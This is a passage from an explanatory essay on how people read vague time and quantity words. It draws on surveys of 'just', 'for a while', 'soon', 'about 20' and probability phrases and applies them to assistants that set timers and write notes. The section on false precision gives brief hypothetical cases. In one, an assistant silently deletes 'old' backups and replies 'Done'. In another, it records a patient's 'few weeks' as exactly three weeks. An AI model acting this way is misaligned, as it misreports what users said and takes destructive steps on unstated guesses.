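Suppose someone came back from a vacation a week ago, which is 10,080 minutes. For a vacation, σ_e is 396,579 minutes, so t / σ_e is 0.025 and the position is 0.510. That is 0.03 above the typical position for "just", or about three quarters of its width, so the score is 0.75 and "I just went on vacation" is still a good description. For brushing teeth, σ_e is only 935 minutes. A week is almost 11 times as long, so the position is practically 1, which is 13 widths from the typical position for "just", and the score is 0 to more than thirty decimal places.

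Solving the formulas for a score of 0.5 gives the time at which "just" and "recently" stop fitting well and "long time ago" starts to:

| Event | σ_e in minutes | "Just" until | "Recently" until | "Long time ago" from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 935 | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Birthday | 314,830 | 15 days | 31 days | 133 days |
| Vacation | 396,579 | 19 days | 39 days | 168 days |
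| Sabbatical | 798,494 | 38 days | 78 days | 338 days |
| Year abroad | 1,240,803 | 59 days | 121 days | 526 days |
| Marriage | 2,334,869 | 110 days | 228 days | 990 days |

Every row has the same pattern on a different scale. "Recently" lasts about twice as long as "just", and "long time ago" starts at about nine times the elapsed time at which "just" ends, whether the row is about a wedding or a toothbrush. The model has these fixed ratios built in, and people may not follow them.

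To check the assumption, Kenneweg and colleagues compared their factorized model with 24 separate bell curves, one for each pair. Both had an average error of 0.20. Sharing meanings therefore did not noticeably reduce accuracy, although the test is not very sensitive, because they measured error against each person's rating. That error includes disagreement between raters, which no single curve could remove. The error was largest for "some time ago", at 0.28 for the factorized model and 0.29 for the separate curves, possibly because people differ most about that expression.

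The factorized model is simpler, with 14 fitted numbers (one for each event and two for each expression) instead of the 48 needed for separate curves. Adding a seventh event takes one more number instead of eight. With 16 events and 16 expressions, the factorized model would need 32 functions instead of 256. Schmidt, Kenneweg and colleagues, in *Question Answering over Linked Data with Vague Temporal Adverbials*, have since built the model into a system that answers questions from databases, so a question containing "recently" can retrieve events recorded only with exact dates.

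The model gives odd results for events close to the present. "Just" scores only 0.88 at the moment an event happens and can only fall from there, because its typical position, 0.48, lies below 0.5, where the formula puts events that have not happened yet. For a vacation, "just" peaks about two weeks before the vacation takes place. "Some time ago" scores 0.34 for something happening right now, when it should score close to 0.

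A harder limitation for an assistant is that the time scales come from the survey, not from known properties of the events. People who brush their teeth twice a day do so about 12 hours apart, and σ_e for brushing is 16 hours. Birthdays are 365 days apart, and σ_e for a birthday is 219 days. The scale is longer than the usual gap for brushing but shorter for birthdays, so a program could not calculate it from frequency alone. Kenneweg and colleagues suggest grouping events with similar durations and frequencies, but they have not yet tested whether a new event can use its group's scale. The order of the events in the table suggests that rarity matters. Marriage has the longest scale even though a wedding lasts only a day, but the raters may have been thinking of the whole marriage.

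The model also covers only the past. Its formula assigns positions from 0 to 0.5 to future events, so "soon" could have a curve there, but Kenneweg and colleagues collected no ratings to fit one.

### How long "for a while" lasts

In *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions*, Cao and Schuster measured how many minutes people associate with "for a bit", "for a while" and "for some time". They recruited 40 native English speakers born in the UK and split them between two scenes. In one, a man was queuing at an airport check-in desk beside a sign showing the waiting time. In the other, a woman who felt unwell was about to lie down, and her phone showed a timer. For each of nine durations from 5 to 120 minutes, participants divided 100 points among the three phrases and "something else", according to what they thought the person would say. Cao and Schuster excluded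 eight people who gave almost the same answers every time.

In the queue, "for a bit" peaked at 56 points at 15 minutes and fell to 8 at 45 minutes. "For a while" rose from 6 points at 5 minutes to a peak of 46 at an hour. Both phrases were about equally likely at 30 minutes. "For some time" scored much like "for a while", and Cao and Schuster suspect that these two are largely interchangeable.

"For a bit" scored differently in the scene with the timer, staying between 35 and 48 points from 5 minutes to an hour. A 45-minute rest can be "a bit", though a 45-minute queue is usually "a while". This fits the idea that people judge a duration by what is usual for the activity. But the scenes also differed in that the sign showed how long the man would wait, whereas the woman might have stayed in bed after her timer went off.

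These figures show which phrase people expect for a known duration. To infer a duration from the phrase, an assistant also needs to know how common each duration is. If the points reflect how often speakers would choose each phrase, "for a bit" is about seven times as likely for a 15-minute queue as for a 45-minute one. At an airport where 45-minute queues are seven times as common as 15-minute ones, someone who hears "I'll be here for a bit" should consider the two equally likely. The 15-minute peak is therefore not a safe default reading of "a bit", even for queues.

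Cao and Schuster assume that each phrase has only a minimum length, which varies with the context and the speaker. On this assumption, "for a bit" is literally true of a two-hour queue. Its rating falls because "for a while" becomes the better choice, just as "most" becomes a better choice than "some" in the study of red circles.

The minimum can also shift after a few examples. In a second experiment, 60 new participants listened to a man in the same queue. Half heard him say "for a bit" five times when the sign showed 30 minutes, and the other half heard "for a while" instead. Afterwards, each group expected him to describe a 30-minute wait with the phrase they had heard. Cao and Schuster conclude that listeners learn what a particular speaker means by these phrases, but they concede that the groups also saw different waiting times. The "bit" group saw 30 and 45 minutes and the "while"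 group saw 15 and 30, so the "bit" group may only have learned that queues at this airport are long.

A system that has to interpret "for a while" for things other than queues and rests needs to know how long they usually last, and researchers have collected some of this knowledge. Pan, Mulkar and Hobbs (2006) point out that government policies typically last between one and ten years and that weather conditions persist for between three hours and a day. People use such knowledge without noticing when they infer that a war that started yesterday is almost certainly still going on, or that a hurricane that started last year is over. Texts rarely give the duration, so a program that reads the news has to get it from somewhere else.

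Pan and colleagues therefore had annotators estimate how long events last. *An Annotated Corpus of Typical Durations of Events*, from the Information Sciences Institute, covers 58 news articles and gives lower and upper bounds for event durations. The guidelines ask annotators to cover only 80% of cases and ignore exceptions. In one example, a girl sees a dolphin swim at a zoo. She could have been seeing it swim for five months if she were its keeper and it were five months old, but annotators should leave out that possibility because it is so unlikely.

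An assistant could use the same rule for its defaults. If a user asks which policies "stayed in place for a while", the assistant could start from one to ten years, and if the question is about rain, from a few hours. The bounds do not show where in the range "a while" falls. Cao and Schuster's results for an airport queue suggest that "for a while" describes longer waits than "for a bit", but they did not ask participants how long such queues usually last, so their data cannot connect either phrase to a typical duration.

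### What "soon" and "in a few minutes" mean

The evidence on delays is much thinner, and most of it comes from polls. *An 'Irish minute' can range from nearly 3 minutes to 11*, from the Irish news site The Journal, reports a survey of 1,000 people by the lender EBS about how long "I'll be there in a minute" means. The answer was 4 minutes 59 seconds. Five minutes is too far from one for "in a minute" to be a loose way of saying one minute, so the phrase is better seen as an idiom for a short delay. May and colleagues treat the German equivalents of "just a second" and "do you have a minute?" in the same way, as vague expressions that contain an exact unit.

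The survey's county averages, which run from 2 minutes 52 seconds in Leitrim to 11 minutes 30 seconds in Carlow, are less reliable. Its 1,000 respondents would average only about 40 per county, and a thinly populated county such as Leitrim probably had far fewer. A couple of people who answered "an hour" could produce Carlow's figure.

YouGov's *If before you're planning to meet someone they text* (2021) put a similar question to a larger sample. The poll asked 5,051 US adults how late they generally expect someone who texts "running a few minutes late" to be. The most common answer drew 51% and the next 23%, so respondents disagreed even about an everyday message that includes the unit.

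Neither poll concerns "soon", which is harder to measure because it has no unit. "In a few days" most likely means days and not weeks, but as May and colleagues note, "soon" on its own does not indicate whether to think in minutes or months. The listener has to get the unit from the event. In *Not When But Whether*, Robertson (2023) reports that tense made no difference to how far away English and Dutch speakers rated a future event, as in "Ellie arrives later on" and "Ellie will arrive later on".

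No survey described here shows that "soon" covers the same range as "recently", which is about a month for a vacation and two hours for brushing teeth. There is reason to expect a difference, because a future event, unlike a past one, often has no particular time yet, and the speaker may be using "soon" to convey something other than timing. *Managing Uncertainty in Time Expressions for Virtual Assistants* (Rong, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) combined surveys, interviews and a large collection of written messages to study how people use imprecise time expressions. It found that people use them to convey uncertainty and to show how important a task is, among other reasons. "Call the plumber soon" may be mostly about priority, in which case the right response is to move the task up the list, and any particular hour would be a guess.

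Rong and colleagues also describe what happens when an assistant simply picks a value. A user asks for a work reminder "this afternoon", and it arrives at 12 p.m., when the user is out at lunch. Noon is technically the start of the afternoon, but a person would have chosen a time later in the afternoon.

### Storing "a few months" without a number

A program can record a vague duration without choosing a number for it. In TimeML, an international standard for marking events and times in text, annotators put a tag called TIMEX3 around each time expression and record its type, such as a date or a duration, and its value. *TimeML Annotation Guidelines, Version 1.1* (Saurí, Littman and colleagues, 2004) gives "4 months" the value P4M, where P stands for a period and M for months, and "20 minutes" the value PT20M, where the T shows that M means minutes. For "in recent months", an X replaces the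 number, which gives PXM, and a marker called temporalFunction is set to "true" to show that a program still has to work out the value. "A few months" also becomes PXM.

The placeholder PXM keeps the unit and the fact that the speaker gave no number. A later step can then fill in the number from context or ask the user. If the first step had written P4M, the later one could not distinguish "four months" from "a few months", and false precision would enter the system unnoticed. But a program cannot add PXM to today's date, sort it against P5M or tell whether the period is over. "A few months" and "many months" also both become PXM, so the difference between them is lost.

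Words without a unit lose even more detail when annotated. The *TIMEX2 quick guide* (2002) gives "recently" the value PAST_REF, a bare reference to the past, in TIMEX2, the scheme on which TIMEX3 builds. If "just" and "long time ago" get the same value, the annotation loses a difference that is obvious to native speakers, such as the one between one hour and ten for a toothbrush.

May and colleagues propose that TimeML keep more information by recording a "meaning" alongside the value. The meaning can include a direction and a rough size. For "in a few days", it is the date of the document plus 0000-00-0X, where the last two digits count days and X stands for any number from 1 to 9. For "decades ago", it is the date of the document minus 00XX, a two-digit number of years. A program can use this to rule out some dates, such as a date a month away for an event "in a few days". The size is crude,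 though. The range for "a few days" includes one day, which is not a few, and stops at nine only because ten has two digits.

May and colleagues applied their scheme to 119 German news texts and found 1,910 time expressions, of which 568, or almost 30%, were vague. The share was 44% in articles from the newspaper *Die Zeit*, which included reviews, columns and some fiction, and 18% in short news items. Only one of the researchers did the annotation, and their category is wider than strict vagueness because it includes expressions like "between August 13th and 15th", which has no borderline cases. The true share of vague expressions is therefore somewhat lower, but still too high for a program that reads ordinary prose to treat them as exceptions.

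A membership function, which gives each duration a degree of fit from 0 to 1, would keep even more of a phrase's meaning than a placeholder. *Normalisation of imprecise temporal expressions extracted from text*, by Tissot, Del Fabro and colleagues, fits such curves, some of them trapezoids, to three classes of imprecise time expression. A related questionnaire from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, *Cognitive Analysis of Imprecise Temporal Expressions*, asks people how they interpret phrases such as "many days" and "about 2 months" in short fictional sentences. To take invented numbers, a trapezoid for "a few days" might rise from 0 at one day to 1 at three, stay there until five and return to 0 at ten. Seven days would then have a degree of fit of 0.6. A scheduler that stored this curve could set a reminder for the fourth day and still accept a reply on the seventh as roughly on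 time.

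## How far speakers, groups and cultures differ

A scheduler that stores one curve for "a few days" applies it to every speaker, but the phrase's meaning could vary in four ways. One person may mean different things by it in March and in April, and two people may mean different things by it. Average usage may also differ between groups that share a language, such as the old and the young, and between speakers of different languages. What an assistant should do depends on which kind of variation is largest. It can learn from each user if people differ from each other but are individually consistent, but there is little to learn if each person's usage drifts from week to week.

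Most of the evidence concerns words for shares, frequencies and probabilities, because researchers can put interpretations of these words on a common scale from 0 to 100. There are fewer measurements for durations.

### One person over time

Someone who accepts 45% as "many" on Monday and rejects it on Friday may have changed their standard, hesitated over a borderline case or pressed the wrong key. Sarafoglou, Haaf, Szymanik and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, separate these possibilities with a statistical model of true-or-false judgments. Each person has three values for each word: a threshold β, a vagueness α and a response noise γ. For a word such as "most", the probability that the person accepts it for a share c is

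P = γ + (1 − 2γ) × F

where F is 0 if c is below β, and otherwise F = 1 − exp(−(c − β) / α).

Below the threshold, the person answers "true" only by mistake, at the rate γ. Above it, F rises from 0 towards 1, more slowly when α is large. A person with a threshold of 50%, a vagueness (α) of 5 points and a noise rate (γ) of 4% accepts the word 4% of the time when the share is 40%, 62% of the time when it is 55%, and 84% of the time when it is 60%. For "few" and "fewer than half", the scale is reversed.

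The researchers start with rough expectations about these values, called priors, and update them with people's answers. They also assume that participants are somewhat alike, so the whole group's answers make the estimate for each person more stable.

They first applied the model to an experiment by Ramotowska and colleagues (2023). In two sessions about two weeks apart, 63 people read sentences such as "Most of the gleerbs are fizzda", then a percentage ("20% of the gleerbs are fizzda"), and judged whether the first sentence was true. The invented words kept out expectations about real things. Each person made 50 judgments per word in each session. In a new experiment, 178 people judged the same five expressions twice, about a week apart, once from written percentages and once from patterns of 432 dots in two colours. The average thresholds were:

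| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Written percentages | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 49% | 49% | 50% | 39% |
| Most | 50% | 51% | 51% | 42% |
| Many | 45% | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Few | 52% | 51% | 57% | 56% |
| Fewer than half | 51% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

No expression's average threshold changed by more than one point over two weeks. Individual thresholds can change even when the average does not, so the correlation between people's first and second thresholds is a better measure of individual stability. It was 0.92 for "most" and 0.55 for "many". The researchers could not estimate it reliably for the other three expressions, probably because thresholds for them differ little from person to person.

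Ramotowska and colleagues concluded that thresholds are stable. Sarafoglou and colleagues conclude the opposite from the same data, with a Bayes factor (a ratio comparing how well two models predict the data) above 10³⁰⁴. The two conclusions are closer than they sound, because the "stable" model in the new analysis requires every person's threshold, vagueness and noise to be exactly the same in both sessions, so a small change in any of them counts against it. The Bayes factor is strong evidence that something changed, but Sarafoglou and colleagues describe the changes as subtle.

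The choice of model changed the thresholds far more than the passage of two weeks did. Ramotowska and colleagues used a different model and put "most" at about 65% and "few" at about 23%, compared with 50% and 52% in the first column above. A threshold from such a study is therefore a poor default for software, even when the participants are consistent.

Sarafoglou and colleagues also report that the thresholds fell in the same order for each person, for instance with "many" starting below "most". That result reversed when the researchers used narrower priors.

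The dots had a larger effect than the passage of time. People accepted "more than half" from 39% upward, which must be because they misjudged the dots. The vagueness estimates were also higher for dots than for written percentages. They were nearly identical across all five expressions for dots, but differed as expected for written percentages. With written percentages, a person who makes no slips would accept "more than half" 63% of the time at about 0.4 percentage points above its threshold, "most" at about 2.3 points and "many" at about 3.4.

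### Between people

A person can interpret a frequency word consistently and still disagree with a colleague about what it means. Yock and colleagues (2017), in *Sometimes Means Some of the Time*, studied this among doctors in specialist training in Singapore. Their programmes face an annual accreditation survey with the answers "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "very often" and "extremely often", and the accreditor flags a programme if enough trainees answer "sometimes" or higher to questions about breaches of working-hour limits. The researchers fixed "never" at 0 and had trainees place the other four answers on a slider from 0 to 100, separately for eight questions.

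Each trainee was consistent across questions, so one who put "rarely" at 15 for the first question tended to put it near 15 for the others. Trainees differed much more from each other, and many gave values for "rarely" that others gave for "sometimes". How many did so is unclear, because the article's figures conflict. For questions outside working hours, the overlap between neighbouring answers is 11% to 50% in the abstract but 38% to 82% in the results section. The measure is also fragile, because one unusual answer can widen the overlap zone, which runs from the lowest value anyone gave the higher word to the highest value anyone gave the lower one.

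The sample was also small. Of 652 trainees, 186 finished the questionnaire, and the researchers dropped 67 of those as careless because their numbers did not rise from "rarely" to "extremely often". Despite these problems, the finding that trainees were more consistent with themselves than with one another still holds, and it fits the wide spread in the German students' typical values for "often".

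People underestimate how much others differ in their readings of probability phrases. In 1988, Brun and Teigen asked medical doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' readings. Their 2003 review, *Verbal Expressions of Probability and Uncertainty*, reports that the ranges contained less than 65% of those readings on average. It also reports a study by Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994) in which auditors' 90% ranges for 23 phrases contained 56% of the readings.

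If readings follow a bell curve and the ranges are centred on it, the doctors' ranges were a little over half as wide as they should have been, and the auditors' slightly under half. The ranges may also have been off-centre, for instance if each doctor centred the range on their own reading. Either way, the doctors overestimated how similar their colleagues were to them.

Teigen and Brun give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a cure is "possible", meaning a 5% chance, while the patient understands 70%, and nothing in the conversation reveals the difference. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, calls this "an illusion of communication". The same illusion can affect requests to an assistant. A user who thinks everyone knows what "soon" means has no reason to add a time, and a designer may set the default by intuition without seeing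 any need to check it.

### Groups that share a language

Surveys often compare groups by the share of each that answers "often". This works only if the groups mean the same thing by the word. Suppose 40-year-olds say they "often" go for a walk if they walk five times a week, and 80-year-olds if they walk three times. If the same share of both groups answers "often", the survey will wrongly suggest that they walk equally often.

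Schaeffer raised this problem in a 1991 paper on survey comparisons, and Schneider and Stone (2016) reported that the meaning of frequency words on a quality-of-life questionnaire depends on the respondent's age and medical status. Rocconi, Dumford and Butler (2020) cite both in *Examining the Meaning of Vague Quantifiers in Higher Education*, but they found that vague answers corresponded closely to numerical ones in a large national survey of US college students. The students adapted what they meant by "sometimes", "often" and "very often" to what each question was about. Some differences by student characteristics remained, but Rocconi and colleagues still consider the vague options appropriate.

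Schaeffer's explanation for why groups differ is that respondents place themselves on such a scale partly by comparing themselves with similar people. If so, the 80-year-old may mean the same thing by "often" as anyone else but be using a different comparison group. Wänke's survey experiments support this view. An assistant that relied on a table of interpretations by age would then misread "often" whenever the topic called for a different comparison, for example if the 80-year-old were describing a grandchild's walks.

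Samples from a single group also differ. In Doupnik and Richter's comparison of American and German accountants, the Americans read "remote" as 16.4% on average, while two earlier studies of American accountants and auditors found 9.4% and 12.3%. A seven-point gap between two nationalities could therefore reflect differences between samples rather than nationality. The American samples agreed much better on "probable" and "likely", which Doupnik and Richter's accountants put at about 71% each.

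Readings of probability phrases from one English-speaking country can transfer fairly well to others. Budescu and colleagues asked people in the United States what four probability phrases meant in daily use and used the answers to set a range for each phrase. They then compared these ranges with what Australian and British respondents thought the phrases meant in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. About 40% of the Australian and British readings fell within the American ranges, compared with 26% within the IPCC's own. The rest fell outside the American ranges mostly because people within each country disagree too much for any single range to cover all their readings.

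For times of day, the differences between English-speaking countries are easier to see. *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter* (2018) gives the average time at which people in different countries tweeted greetings in autumn 2016. "Good night" averaged 19:49 in the UK and 21:10 in Canada, and people in some southern European countries wished each other good night after midnight. These averages depend on bedtimes and on who uses Twitter, and they don't show when "tonight" begins, so a reminder for "tonight" should not move by 81 minutes because the user is Canadian.

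The same phrase can also refer to the past in one country and the future in another. In *Just Now*, a post on a linguists' mailing list, Frank (1999) cites the *Oxford Guide to English Usage*, which describes "just now" meaning "in a little while" as a peculiarity of South African English. He was answering an American who took the phrase to mean "very recently".

The length of a South African "just now" is much less certain. Wright (1987), *"Not now" not "just now"*, is a scholarly article on such phrases. The Ocean Code's *South Africa time survey* collected readings in minutes for three South African sayings, but it recruited people over the internet, so they may not have represented the population or answered independently. Popular accounts are anecdotal. In *Time Debate*, the South African website Good Things Guy jokes that "just now" could be today, next week or never. An assistant could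 rely on the usage guide for whether the phrase refers to the past or the future, but it would need a proper survey before using the phrase to set a timer.

### Different languages

The largest comparison across languages also tested the IPCC's probability phrases, which have fixed meanings, such as more than 90% for "very likely" and less than 33% for "unlikely". Budescu and colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for the probability each sentence was meant to convey.

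Their main result is that people in every sample read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, the vast majority took "very likely" in a sentence about heat waves to mean around 70%.

Budescu and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to see either the phrases as they appear in the reports or the same phrases followed by the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Participants who saw the range gave readings that were closer to the IPCC's definitions and more alike across languages, so readings must have differed somewhat between languages without it.

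In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked 110 students in London and 84 in Jinan, in eastern China, what probability best matched each of the IPCC's seven phrases, in English or Chinese. They then repeated the study with 80 people in a London park and 105 in a Jinan park. The Chinese students' answers were about 20 points from 50% on average, compared with 32 for the British students. In the parks the gap was smaller, at 19 points against 24, and it reversed for "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", with the British closer to 50%.

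Part of the gap comes from translation. The official Chinese report rendered "unlikely" as *bù kěnéng*, which means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students read it as 0%. Harris and colleagues replaced that phrase in their main analysis but kept the others. The report's word for "likely" is *kěnéng*, and the median Chinese reading of it was 50% in both studies, the same as for "about as likely as not". Lau and Ranyard (1999) had found Chinese speakers using *kěnéng* for probabilities from 20% to 95%, so the Chinese participants were reading a word with a wider range than "likely". Harris and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the culture.

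People within each country also disagreed a lot. Only 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students put the seven phrases in the order the IPCC intended. The middle half of the students' answers spanned 26 points on average in China and 13 in Britain.

### Whether to guess from the user's group

If groups differ on average in how they read vague terms, knowing a user's group can in principle help a model guess what the user means. How much it helps depends on how much readings vary between groups compared with within them.

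The test statistics reported by Harris and colleagues imply, as a rough estimate, that country accounted for about 15% of the variation in how far students' readings lay from 50%, and about 3% among people in the parks. Guessing the average for a person's country instead of the overall average reduces the typical error only to √(1 − share) of its size, where the share is the fraction of variation that country accounts for. The table applies the same formula to a person's own earlier threshold in the two-week experiment, where the share is the square of the correlation.

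| What the guesser knows | Share of variation | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Country (park visitors) | 3% | 1% |
| Country (students) | 15% | 8% |
| The person's earlier threshold for "many" | 30% | 16% |
| The person's earlier threshold for "most" | 85% | 61% |

The rows come from different words and tasks, and the last two overstate how much personal history would help an assistant, because each threshold rests on 50 judgments and an assistant may have only one earlier remark to go on. But even a little imperfect personal evidence could match an 8% gain. Cao and Schuster's listeners seemed to adapt to one speaker after only five examples.

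The gain from knowing a speaker's group would be smaller than the table suggests, because an assistant usually has to infer the group from a name, a spelling or phrasing. If two groups are equal in size and the inference is right 80% of the time, the share of variation explained by group falls to (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 36% of its former value. For the students, that share falls from 15% to about 5%, and the reduction in error drops below 3%.

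Harris and colleagues' Chinese participants were reading Chinese, so the study does not show that someone from Jinan who writes "likely" in an English email means 50%. The data justify interpreting *kěnéng* and "likely" differently, and an assistant can do this based on the language of the request, without guessing the user's nationality.

Adjusting for a person's group may help slightly on average, but it is unfair to atypical members because it treats everyone as typical. An 80-year-old who runs marathons and asks for "a slight increase" in training would get an increase suited to a typical 80-year-old. If the assistant doesn't mention the adjustment, the runner cannot object to it. Explanations of group differences also tend to go beyond the evidence. The Twitter study found that people in the United States tweeted "buenos días" at 08:09 on average and "good morning" at 08:33. It linked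 the 24-minute difference to Spanish speakers' presence in low-wage jobs with early starts, but the tweets contain no information about anyone's job.

A good reply to these objections is that ignoring groups is not neutral. An assistant that gives everyone the same reading of "soon" most likely gets it from whichever speakers supplied most of the data. Speakers of a smaller variety of English would then get the wrong reading every time, while everyone else got a reasonable one. The reply is strongest where a group uses a phrase in a different sense, as South Africans do with "just now". It is weak where two groups use a phrase in the same sense and their readings mostly overlap, as they seem to for most of the words in this section.

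The wording of a request often shows whether "just now" refers to the past or the future. In "Dinner will be ready just now", the word "will" places the phrase in the future, whatever the speaker's nationality. An assistant that notices the tense needs to know where the user is from only to estimate the number of minutes, and nobody has yet published a reliable figure for South Africans.

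## What false precision is

An assistant without a reliable figure for a South African "just now" can still set a timer for 20 minutes. It commits false precision only if it reports the 20 minutes, or acts on them, as if the speaker had fixed that figure. False precision takes three forms:

- The assistant reports a vague statement back as an exact one. A user mentions having had a cough "for a few weeks", and the assistant's note for the doctor gives the duration as three weeks.
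- The assistant acts on a silent assumption, which is a value that it picks for a vague word without telling the user. Asked to delete "old" backups, it deletes everything from before last month and replies "Done".
- The assistant gives a range narrower than people's readings justify. Its note has "3–4 weeks", although some people would still say "a few weeks" after five or six.

Even a cautious-looking range has exact edges. Green and van Deemter make this point in *Vagueness as Cost Reduction* about an experiment in which "between 0.5 and 1.5g of cocoa" counted as vague information. No amount is a borderline case of that range, so the range is not vague, only less specific than "1g". People also tend to make such ranges too narrow, as did the doctors who misjudged their colleagues' readings.

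False precision is different from a bad guess. If an assistant takes "a while" to mean 30 seconds but tells the user and offers to change it, it has guessed badly without misrepresenting anyone. The note that gives the cough's duration as "three weeks" misrepresents the patient even if the cough began exactly 21 days earlier, because the doctor will think the patient counted.

### Timers, lists and "about 20"

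In harder cases, it helps to ask whether the assistant treats the value just as it would if the user had stated it.

When a user asks for a reminder "in a while", the assistant might set a timer for 30 minutes, which is more exact than the request. If the user is on a phone call when the 30 minutes are up, the assistant can wait until the call ends if it remembers choosing the number itself, but it will interrupt if it takes the number for the user's instruction. The opposite problem occurs when a timer accepts only whole minutes and is therefore less exact than the user, so that someone who says "in 90 seconds" gets a reminder after one minute or two.

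Any list has some length, so offering five options when a user asks for "a few" does not imply that "a few" means five. The user can also see how many there are, so the assumption is visible. False precision begins when the assistant treats "a few" as exactly five, and so drops an excellent sixth option or adds a poor fifth one.

A user who says "about 20" gives a number but doesn't say how far from it the assistant may go. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) describes "around 20" as true of every number from 20 − t to 20 + t, where the tolerance t has no fixed value. That interval includes 20 for any t, so buying exactly 20 is always safe. But it would be a mistake for the assistant to store "20" and forget the tolerance, because it would then turn down a pack of 18 that the user would happily accept.

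People disagree about whether leaving out "about" misreports a speaker. In *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, Katzir and Ariel (2026) presented sentences such as "There are about 30 marbles in the red bowl", said by John, to 236 native speakers of American English. Only 31% accepted the paraphrase "According to what John said, there are 30 marbles in the red bowl". In a second version of the experiment, 68% of 234 people accepted it.

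Both versions used the same paraphrase, but the first began by teaching participants that someone who says "about 90" has not asserted a specific quantity. It also showed them explicit ranges, such as "27–33", where the second had "close to 30". So most people accepted the paraphrase without "about" until something drew their attention to the omission. An assistant's notes may well reach a reader who needs to know that a number is approximate, such as a caterer, so keeping "about" is safer.

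### Whether an agent can avoid it

An agent, meaning a language model that uses software tools as well as writing text, must enter exact values when it calls a tool. If a user says "in a while", any time the agent enters is more exact than what the user said, so acting on it may seem to be false precision by definition.

This argument omits part of the definition, which requires acting *as if the speaker had fixed* the value. Any action is more specific than the request behind it. In Zhang's story about the party, John had to buy some particular number of apples to buy "a few apples", and buying five did not commit him to the view that Mary meant five. Similarly, an agent that enters 1,800 seconds has chosen a value without yet claiming that the user meant it. Choosing a sensible value is a matter of deciding under uncertainty, but whatever the agent chooses, it should be truthful about what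 the user meant, which it can always do by saying that it chose the value itself.

The answer works less well once other programs get involved, because software often treats the stored value as what the user said. A calendar entry for 15:30 looks the same whether the user asked for 15:30 or the agent guessed it. Another program, or the same agent a day later, has no record that it was a guess, just as the code P4M doesn't distinguish "four months" from "a few months". An agent can prevent this by putting the user's words in a notes field beside the value. If the tool has no such field, the agent can still tell the user, for example by writing "I'll check back in about half an hour". If it does neither, its unstated assumption becomes a false report once someone reads the entry as the user's instruction.

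### Whether a round number already means "about"

Perhaps the agent does not need to add anything, because readers take a round number as a guess. Few people who read "I'll check back in 30 minutes" expect a message after exactly 1,800 seconds. A message that comes slightly early or late falls within what Lasersohn calls the pragmatic halo of "30 minutes", and the linguist Manfred Krifka has argued that round numbers are especially likely to be meant approximately.

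In Katzir and Ariel's summary of Krifka's reasoning, a number can belong to a fine scale (39, 40, 41, 42) or a coarse one (35, 40, 45, 50). On the coarse scale, "forty" also covers the numbers around 40. A speaker who wants to convey "somewhere from 39 to 42" could use any of the four numbers, but "forty" is the simplest to say. Listeners know this, so they take "forty" as approximate and "forty-two" as exact. The approximate reading is also more likely to be true because it covers a range of values instead of just one.

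People round numbers when they speak. Katzir and Ariel cite a 2002 study by Van Der Henst and colleagues in which people who were asked the time tended to give answers like 6:15 when it was 6:13. They also cite an experiment in which participants rounded the time of a car accident more often for a neighbour than for the police.

Katzir and Ariel's experiments tested whether listeners allow for this. In one, 420 people read a statement such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl", then learned that there were 33, and judged whether the statement was a reasonable description. The odds of acceptance were about 12 times as high for round numbers as for sharp ones, such as "32" when there were 35, though the estimate is uncertain and could be anywhere from 3 to 43. In another experiment with the same sentences, 420 people judged whether the speaker was *right*. Only 15% accepted a number that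 was off by three, and round numbers had no detectable advantage.

The paraphrase experiments gave a similar result. When John said "30", 99% of participants accepted "30" as a paraphrase, 10% accepted "27–33" and 37% accepted "close to 30". The 37% overstates how loosely people read the number, because 21% accepted "close to 30" even when John said "exactly 30". Again, round and sharp numbers did not differ reliably. Katzir and Ariel conclude that people know that speakers round but do not allow for it unless a question makes them think about the speaker.

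These results concern counted objects, and the participants did not know why the number mattered. Measurements may be different. In a 2022 study by Beltrama and Schwarz, which Katzir and Ariel discuss, 35% to 45% of participants accepted "200" as right when the true figure was 207.06. Durations are measurements too, so readers may interpret "30 minutes" more loosely than "30 marbles". An agent should not rely on a round number to show that a count is approximate. If its notes say that the user wants 20 chairs, readers will probably think the user wants exactly 20.

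### How language models read numbers

People sometimes use numbers they don't mean even approximately. Someone who says a kettle cost $10,000 is complaining about the price, and a listener who recorded the price as $10,000 would be committing false precision. A listener who hears "$50" has to decide whether the price could also have been $51.

*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with people on both kinds of loose number. The human data came from a 2014 experiment by Kao and colleagues. In each story, someone bought a kettle, a watch or a laptop and told a friend what it cost, for example "It cost $1,000". The models rated, from 0 to 1, how probable various true prices were. These prices clustered around $50, $500, $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000, and each cluster had one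 round price and three sharp ones, such as $51. The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

The models read the numbers too literally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one that was consistently more likely to treat higher prices as exaggerations, and it matched people best on kettles. People slightly favored an exact reading of non-round prices, while the models strongly favored an exact reading of round ones. A model like this would treat a budget of "$50" as stricter than one of "$51".

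The models made these errors despite having the right background knowledge, which they did not apply when they interpreted what someone said. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked directly how likely each price was for each item, the models' answers correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then put each model's estimates into a formula for a listener who reasons about why the speaker chose a number, much like the speaker model that explained the descriptions of red circles. The formula's results correlated with human interpretations at above 0.9, while the models' direct interpretations reached only 0.37 to 0.53.

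A single worked example of the reasoning in the prompt helped two of the models a lot:

| | Without the example | With the example |
|---|---|---|
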